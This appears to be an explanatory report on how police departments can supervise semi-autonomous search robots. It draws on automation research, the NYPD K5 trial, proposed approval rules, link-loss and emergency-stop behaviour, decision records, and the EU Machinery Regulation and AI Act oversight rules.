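The main objection to supervised autonomy concerns failure and is older than rescue robots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with factories and power plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. For police, that could mean software drives the robot on sidewalks and an officer takes over only when it is stuck on a muddy bank in the dark.

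An operator who supervises robots may not have driven one for months when they have to take over. Bainbridge notes that manual skills fade without use, especially timing and knowing how hard to push a control. A takeover usually comes when conditions are unusual, so it calls for more skill than ordinary driving.

The officer also lacks recent knowledge of the robot. Workers who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who takes control of a sliding robot has only a few seconds to do this. Bartlett describes a 2004 study in which more automation let operators pay more attention to a search robot's video. However, they paid less attention to its location and orientation, and felt lost if they had to drive again.

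Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, so telling the supervisor to watch more carefully won't help. Monitoring has to be automated with alarms, and someone then has to notice if an alarm stops working. Requiring a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

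Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends decisions. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought the most likely cause of poor awareness was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

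*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced awareness and made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. A software update could therefore lower a department's NASA-TLX workload scores while making its supervisors less able to handle an automation failure.

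Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a defender of such experiments, doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Their doubt is a good reason not to use the 18 experiments to estimate a figure for police robots. The practical worry remains, though, because a police department still has no evidence that its officers would recover well.

The robot studies were too short to show how a supervisor copes with a sudden failure in the second hour of a quiet search. The sessions with learned alerts lasted ten minutes, and CSIRO's field missions lasted 30 minutes.

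### Keeping the supervisor involved

Designers can divide a task between the operator and the computer. Endsley and Kiris found that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) then tested several of these intermediate arrangements. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, they recovered less well if they hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves.

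This only partly supports the case for supervised robots, because software takes over the steering. An officer who chooses where to search and judges every finding will stay involved in the search, but will not get better at driving tasks such as reversing a robot out of a ditch.

Keeping the final decision may make people more alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots who kept control over releasing the weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than those under full automation. A supervisor who has to confirm each possible sighting of a missing person is in a similar position, although a search differs greatly from a weapons task.

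What people do with the attention they save also matters. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers of automated cars became less aware than manual drivers when they turned to unrelated tasks, but could become more aware when they had a reason to look for things around them. Search supervisors have that reason, but they will benefit from it only if the screen shows them something more useful than the robots' positions along their routes.

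Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because controls that quietly compensate for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. A robot that keeps correcting for a slipping wheel should therefore report the slip while it is still moving.

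### Where remote operators look

Supervisors have to notice a struggling robot before they can help it, and a stuck robot is easy to miss. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) used an eye tracker to record where 12 novices looked as each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, with three cameras per robot. The robots had arms and worked indoors, and one of the three scenarios was a search for a missing person in a hallway.

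Participants tended to look across at the other robot when it was handling an object or doing something with a clear purpose. They glanced at it less often while it was driving or idle than the time it spent doing so would suggest. Several participants' comments fit this pattern. One got bored when a robot became stuck and took an interest again when it seemed to discover something. Another often couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do.

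Ground robots spend most of a search driving but need the most help when they have stopped, and the supervisor may then be looking elsewhere. An alert can draw the supervisor's attention back to a stopped robot. The display could also show each robot's current purpose, such as "looking behind the hedge", so that the supervisor can tell a pause from a breakdown.

These are early results. The participants had to talk to the robots aloud, which may have changed where they looked, and each saw a different pair of videos. They could not intervene and had no radio to answer. The tool is meant to help designers adapt displays and robot behaviour to individual operators, but Zhou, Hong and Porfirio have not yet tested whether doing so improves supervision.

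### Copilot: scheduling the supervisor's own work

Team CoSTAR tried to reduce another load, remembering what to do next. Before each run in the Subterranean Challenge, the team had to power up every robot, start its software, check its sensors and send it into the course. At first, a crew member read out paper checklists and directed the operator. When the limit on people in the staging area fell from ten to five, the team wanted software to take over that role.

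The first version of the Copilot software mostly shifted the supervisor's workload rather than reducing it. It reminded the supervisor of each task, but the supervisor still had to start most tasks, do part of them by hand and confirm that they had succeeded. It showed only the four nearest tasks at the top of a scrolling list, which became unwieldy as the team added robots. The developers redesigned it "to reduce and not just shift workload" (*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*).

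The new version of Copilot generates the tasks for whichever robots the supervisor selects. Each task has a duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come first. Setting up and launching four robots takes about 60 tasks. Copilot recalculates the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and also when a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy. It carries out many tasks itself, checks whether they worked and retries those that failed. If the retries also fail, it reports the task to the supervisor. The supervisor decides whether to send a robot into the course.

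In one preliminary run at the final event, the team launched six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. At the earlier event, without Copilot, it had needed more than five and a half minutes per robot. Copilot doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the team had also redesigned its interface and worked on the robots between the two events. In the prize run, the first three robots each left in under a minute, but some robots then failed and the team had to add two replacements.

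The developers did not measure the supervisor's workload. When reviewing findings became faster, they lowered the detection threshold and had the supervisor check nearly six times as many in the same total time. That was a sensible way to find more objects, but it wouldn't have made the job easier. The interface could handle 11 robots, but the developers settled on about six, mainly because of limited bandwidth, and noted that fewer robots also meant less work.

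During the prize run, the supervisor also went back to the old map program to investigate problems, because the new interface did not show the robots' estimates of which ground was risky. A display designed for normal operation can leave out information a supervisor needs to take over.

Police could use something like Copilot at the start of a search, when an officer has to unload three robots from a van, check them and place them while the commander is still interviewing the wife. It would be less useful an hour later, when the next job may depend on an unexpected phone call.

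### The K5 in Times Square

A robot that drives itself can still take up people's time. In September 2023, New York's mayor announced a two-month trial of the K5, a security robot of about 400 pounds, in the Times Square subway station. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement*, the robot would patrol from midnight to 6 a.m. with a police officer at all times. The mayor praised the lease price of $9 an hour. When a reporter asked how the robot saved money if it needed officers, he replied that the escort would end with the trial.

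Knightscope designed the K5 to work without handlers, but police officers escorted it on patrol for the whole run, according to WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024). The New York Daily News put the number at two officers at all times (Sommerfeldt, *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*, 2024), which would mean two hours of police time for every hour of patrol. Officials wanted the officers there to answer the public's questions and protect the robot from vandals. Gothamist's *There's a new sheriff in Times Square … and it's an NYPD robot* reported that police staff also reviewed the software's performance with Knightscope every week.

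Nobody can work out the total from public reports, because it is unclear how often the K5 patrolled. A security officer said he rarely saw it away from its charging station, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*.

Zhou and colleagues cite the K5 as a warning, writing that police retired it two months into a six-month deployment because it had limited effectiveness and imposed a burden. News reports support the claim about the burden, but not the rest of the explanation. The trial was planned to last two months, under a six-month lease. Sommerfeldt reported that the city left the robot in storage after the trial and did not say why. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* (404 Media, 2026) reports that city leaders also did not answer when reporters asked why they hadn't renewed the lease, and that at least 13 of 21 security-robot programmes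 since 2015 had ended.

The subway trial did not measure cognitive load, and a busy station attracts more curious people than a suburban sidewalk at night. But it shows how a department can overlook work that falls on someone other than the operator. *Minding the Stop-Gap* (2025), based on observations at several sites with robots, found that dealing with unexpected robot errors could make workers less efficient, and that this extra work could persist even though people often regarded it as temporary. If one officer comfortably supervises three robots while two others walk behind the robots, the commander has three fewer people for other work.

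### Requirements that a department can test

A department can turn these findings into tests to run before it buys a fleet. The table assumes a two-hour exercise at night with three robots, ordinary officers and a working police radio. The pass marks are suggestions to adjust after a trial, since no study has established them.

| Requirement | Test | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| No routine steering | Give the robots routes with kerbs, parked cars and pedestrians | Officers drive each robot for less than a minute an hour |
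| One shared map for people and robots | Ask the supervisor to locate every officer and robot and name the unsearched ground | Correct answers from one screen, with no second login |
| Recovery from common faults | Block a path, cut the radio link and put a branch under a wheel | Robots solve eight in ten problems alone and report the others |
| Limited interruptions | Count alerts from the whole fleet | At most one non-urgent alert every two minutes, and none during radio calls |
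| Quick recall of a robot's recent history | Call the supervisor away for five minutes, then ask what one robot has done | A correct answer within 15 seconds |
| Practice in taking over | Have the supervisor free a stuck robot without warning | Free within two minutes, with no damage |

If each alert takes 15 seconds to handle, one every two minutes would take up an eighth of the supervisor's time. Three robots that requested help as often as the Spot with learned alerts would exceed that rate unless their routes were much easier. Urgent alerts, such as a possible sighting or a robot near the water, should reach the supervisor immediately.

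A supervisor who switches to a robot needs to know what it has already tried, for example that a robot in a creek has tried the left side of a branch twice. A ten-second replay or three lines of text would be enough to show this.

Practice will be hard to arrange in a small department. Bainbridge's operators watched their plant every day, but a police department may send its robots out only a few times a year, so its officers will be out of practice at both supervising and driving. Short monthly drills could cover both skills, with the officers who will be on duty at night rather than the enthusiast who knows the system best.

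During these exercises, trainers should record NASA-TLX scores, how quickly the supervisor notices each fault, and whether the supervisor still knows where the other robots are. At least one fault should come after more than half an hour in which nothing has gone wrong, and nobody should tell the supervisor to expect it.

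## How the commander keeps authority in practice

A commander can set goals, accept or reject changes, stop a robot and answer for decisions. Each of these needs a mechanism, which works only if the person using it has enough information and time, a working link to the robot and the skill to act.

| Power | Mechanism | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Priority areas on the map, and limits set before launch | An engineer's default settings outweigh the priorities |
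| Reviewing changes | Buttons to approve, edit or reject | The proposal expires during a radio call |
| Stopping a robot | A stop button on the screen and another on the robot | The robot is out of range |
| Answering for decisions | A record of each decision | The record names the person who approved a change but not what that person could see |

If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice they probably fail together. For example, a robot sliding down a bank at the edge of radio range sends poor pictures, leaves the operator little time to react and needs skilled driving. Failures would then be rarer than the calculation suggests, but they would come when the robot most needs help.

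### Sorting decisions by consequence

Nobody can review every movement of three robots, so a department has to decide which movements need a person's approval. The scheme below sorts them by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. It is a reasoned proposal, not an established standard.

| Robot's decision | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Going around a parked car on its route | No approval | The search plan stays the same |
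| Moving to another area | Goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it within 30 seconds | A mistake costs a few minutes |
| Entering private property | Explicit consent | It affects residents, and nobody can undo it |
| Approaching someone who may be the missing man | Explicit consent | The robot could frighten him into the road |
| Abandoning a high-priority area | Explicit consent | It overrides the commander's goals |

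The three rules correspond roughly to levels 7, 6 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. The rule on private property also fits the focus-group paper by Zhou and colleagues, who count negotiating access as work that officers can't delegate.

The software has to identify correctly which decisions belong to the commander. A route planner treats a short cut across a front lawn as a few metres of flat ground, but taking it means entering private property. The robot therefore needs property boundaries on its map, and it should refer uncertain cases to the commander.

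To give the commander a real chance to veto a proposal, the 30-second countdown should start when the proposal appears on the screen and pause during radio calls. If the link is down, the countdown shouldn't start, because the commander's silence doesn't mean agreement if they never received the proposal.

Waiting for approval can also do harm. If approval takes 40 seconds, a man walking at 1 metre per second covers 40 metres. The robot should be free to keep him in view from a distance while it waits.

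Requiring approval for everything would be worse. Thirty approvals an hour at 40 seconds each take 20 minutes. In the earlier staffing example, the officer could work for 42 minutes of each hour and spent 15 of them on the radio. Adding 20 minutes of approvals would leave 7 minutes, which is less than the 11 or so that a single robot needed.

An officer in that position will probably start approving without reading. At five seconds each, the same 30 approvals take two and a half minutes.

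Suppose that 20 of the 30 decisions are detours, seven are moves to another area and three need consent. If the supervisor spends no time on the detours, 10 seconds on each move and 40 seconds on each consent, the total is just over three minutes. The supervisor can then give the three serious decisions proper attention, but some of the seven moves will go ahead with little scrutiny.

A department can check whether supervisors read the proposals by including a few obviously bad ones in its drills, such as sending a robot back to a street it has just searched. If supervisors approve them, there are too many proposals or their on-screen explanations are poor.

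### What a robot does when the link fails

A robot that loses contact has four basic options, and each protects something different.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The commander knows roughly where it is | It may block a path or stay out of reach |
| Return | Contact resumes and its findings arrive | It leaves its area unsearched, and the way back may be blocked |
| Finish its task, then return | The commander gets a complete search | The task may no longer matter |
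| Continue exploring | It covers the most ground | Nobody can redirect it, and it may repeat another robot's work |

Stopping when the signal is lost makes most sense for a robot that someone is driving. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Under the same rule, a robot searching by itself could stop as soon as it entered an area with bad reception.

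In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, each of the CERBERUS team's walking robots kept checking its connection to the base station. Tranzatto and colleagues explain that after several failed checks in a row, the robot retraced its path until the connection came back, unless the supervisor had set a time budget for working out of range.

MARBLE's robots normally compared goals so that two of them wouldn't head for the same place. According to Ohradzansky and colleagues, a robot that lost contact went to its own best goal, even if another robot had chosen the same area. This wasted some effort, but neither robot stood idle waiting for a message.

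Team CoSTAR planned for robots to be out of contact for most of a mission. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that leave the network soon after entering, explore by themselves, and then either return to the network or meet another robot to exchange data. A faster or healthier robot can act as a "data mule", carrying information back for one that can't make the trip.

These designs suited a competition in empty tunnels, where a robot out of contact could do little harm to the public. A police robot beyond radio range may meet bystanders, such as a child on a bicycle, so it should continue only if it can avoid people without help and has clear limits on where it may go.

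### Orders given in advance

A commander who can't reach a robot can still control it through orders given before it left. CERBERUS's supervisor could set a robot's time budget and draw a box around the area it was allowed to explore. The robot's software also sent it home when it had only enough battery left for the trip.

For the creek robot, the commander might approve these orders at launch:

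- Search as far as the footbridge, and stay off roads and out of gardens.
- If the link fails, continue for up to eight minutes, then return.
- If you see a person, stay 10 metres away and keep the camera on them.
- If that person is at the water's edge, sound the alarm and play the recorded message from his wife.

The last order gives consent in advance for an action that would otherwise need approval. It lets the robot act in an emergency when nobody can answer, but the commander has judged the situation without seeing it. The recording might calm the man or draw him along a slippery bank towards the robot. The commander should therefore give such consent only for narrow cases that the robot can recognise reliably.

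Advance orders can also go out of date. If a bus driver reports seeing the man five minutes after the link fails, the creek robot will keep following the old plan. With an eight-minute budget, the commander could hear nothing for 16 minutes, because a robot that travels away from the network for eight minutes may need another eight to get back. A commander who wants news within 10 minutes should set the budget at about five.

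The orders preserve the commander's authority only if the commander, not the manufacturer, chose the limits. Before launch, the screen should show each limit in plain words and require the commander to choose what the robot does if it loses contact. Default settings would save time, but someone in the department should choose them and know the reasons for them.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is useful when a robot is about to hit someone, but halting can create a new danger. Locked wheels hold a robot on a slope only if the ground grips well enough. It slides when

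tan(slope angle) > friction coefficient

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, an illustrative figure for wet mud, a robot with locked wheels slides on any slope steeper than about 17 degrees. On a creek bank that steep, a robot that locks its wheels slides into the water, though it might have stayed under control if it had kept driving slowly along the bank. A four-legged robot that loses motor power collapses, and on a slope it may roll.

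Where a robot stops also matters. In a collapsed building, a robot that halts in the only exit blocks the rescuers behind it, and one as heavy as the 400-pound K5 would be hard to drag out of a doorway. On a road or a railway crossing, the safest response may be to keep moving another three metres.

The Machinery Regulation allows for some of this. Its general rules require an emergency stop to end the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. Those rules apply to a robot's arm, for example, but not to its driving. Instead, self-propelled machines must slow, stop and stay put safely on every type of ground and gradient they are approved for. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup for other protection.

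A search robot should therefore have at least two commands. One halts it at once, for use when a person is in immediate danger. The other sends it to the nearest safe place, where it stops. The supervisor also needs to see which robot each button controls, because stopping all three could halt the one following the missing man.

A halt command may not reach the robot. MARBLE's supervisor sent emergency stops over the same network as every other order, so a robot outside the network could not receive them. In that case, the robot's own sensors have to prevent a collision, and an officer or a passer-by can stop it by pressing a physical button on its body. When the connection returns, the robot shouldn't start moving again without warning.

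### A record of each decision

Zhou and colleagues want the software to record every robot reassignment and every AI-supported plan update. The record would show what changed, what evidence prompted it, who approved it and when. They say this would let reviewers examine and challenge the decision later, and the commander wouldn't have to reconstruct events from radio logs and memory during the search.

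Suppose that the software proposes moving the creek robot after the wife's 10:30 p.m. news that her husband had given up his creek walks. The record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Creek robot moved from the left bank to the lane behind the house |
| Evidence | Wife's statement to an officer at 10:30 |
| Approved by | Commander, 10:33 |
| Left unsearched | Left bank beyond the fallen branch, unless the officer there reaches it by 10:35 |
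| How the approval happened | Proposal on screen for 35 seconds; commander opened the map and changed the destination from the bus shelter to the lane |

The last two rows go beyond what Zhou and colleagues ask for. If searchers later find the man beyond the branch, the fourth row shows that the commander knew about the gap and accepted it for a reason. Without that row, a reviewer might assume that the software had marked the whole bank as clear.

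The fifth row helps show whether the commander thought about the proposal before approving it. A commander who approves a proposal after one second almost certainly hasn't read it. A delay of thirty-five seconds doesn't prove that the commander read it, but changing the destination suggests that the commander considered it.

The record should use different words for "approved", "not vetoed" and "ordered in advance", because those describe very different amounts of human involvement. It should also keep rejected proposals, because if the software suggested the right place to search at 10:15 and the commander refused, the victim's family and the department need to know. A robot that was out of contact should add its own decisions once it is back in contact, with the time it made each one and the time the report arrived.

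Software can fill in most of the record's fields automatically. If officers had to type them, keeping the record would add to the work that robots were supposed to reduce, and the record would be incomplete at busy moments.

### Who answers for a missed victim

Suppose the software ranks the creek last, the commander follows the ranking, and the missing man is found dead by the creek the next morning. Zhou and colleagues want the commander to be able to explain the decision to follow the ranking, but they don't discuss who is to blame if the ranking was wrong.

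One answer is that the commander is responsible for everything the robots do, as for the work of human searchers. The family then has one person to question, and nobody in the department can use the software as an excuse. But the commander could also be blamed for faults they had no way to detect.

It is fairer to separate explaining a decision from being at fault for it. The commander should always explain. Fault should depend on who could have known about the problem and done something about it:

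- If the screen showed that the robot had seen only 40% of the left bank, and the commander had time to read it, the commander made the mistake.
- If the robot reported 95% because its software ignored mud on the lens, the manufacturer is mainly at fault. The department shares the fault if it never tested the robot in mud.
- If the department gave one officer three robots, a radio and 30 approvals an hour, the person who approved that staffing has a lot to answer for.

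Several people may be at fault at once, and courts may apply different tests because liability depends on local law. A similar problem arises in EU law, which tries to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a search, the context includes fatigue, darkness and a ringing phone, and the police department has more control over these conditions than the manufacturer does.

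### The EU's rules on supervised machines

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for overseeing autonomous mobile machinery. Where a remote supervisory function is relevant, it must:

- give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning
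- alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention
- allow only commands to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state
- allow those commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly

The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders. Depending on the risks, it must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or both.

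Some of these rules fit a police search badly. Sending a robot to the bus shelter goes beyond stopping, starting or moving it to safety, so a manufacturer would probably have to provide that command separately. A robot exploring out of radio range might also break the rule against operating without the supervisory function. The regulation describes supervision as "non permanent", which leaves some room for interpretation, but it doesn't specify whether the function is still active when the link is down.

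Many police robots may be exempt from these rules, because the regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The exclusion depends on the design, not the buyer, so a general-purpose robot that a police force buys is probably still covered. Fire and rescue equipment is not on the list of exclusions.

The regulation also requires logs, including a year's data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems. But manufacturers keep those logs only to show the authorities that a machine meets the safety requirements. A department still needs its own decision record, because it could not use those logs to explain to a family why nobody searched the creek.

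### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with who decides. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it "in a safe state", as quoted by activemind.legal. The requirement for a safe stop fits the warning about slopes and exits.

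*Article 14* requires at least two competent people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, which could matter if a robot recognised the missing man's face. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed how the Act treats robots. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI that serves as a safety component of machinery, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

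| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 starts to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Software that ranks search areas may come under Annex III even if it isn't part of a robot. The annex covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, including police. Ranking where officers should go next is similar to dispatching them, but it is unclear whether the annex covers a search that has already started.

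Even where Article 14 applies, it will be hard to tell whether a department complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining "effective" oversight remains a challenge and predicts that testing for it will be complex. A system that gives the commander an override button but only four seconds to use it might satisfy a checklist. Drills with bad proposals and broken communication links would show much more about whether the oversight works.

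None of these EU rules bind a police department in Virginia. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has worked with the standards body ASTM International on methods for testing response robots on abilities such as crossing rough ground and keeping a radio link. A department can use these tests to compare robots before buying. The tests measure what a robot can do, so the department would still have to write its own rules on which decisions need a person's consent.
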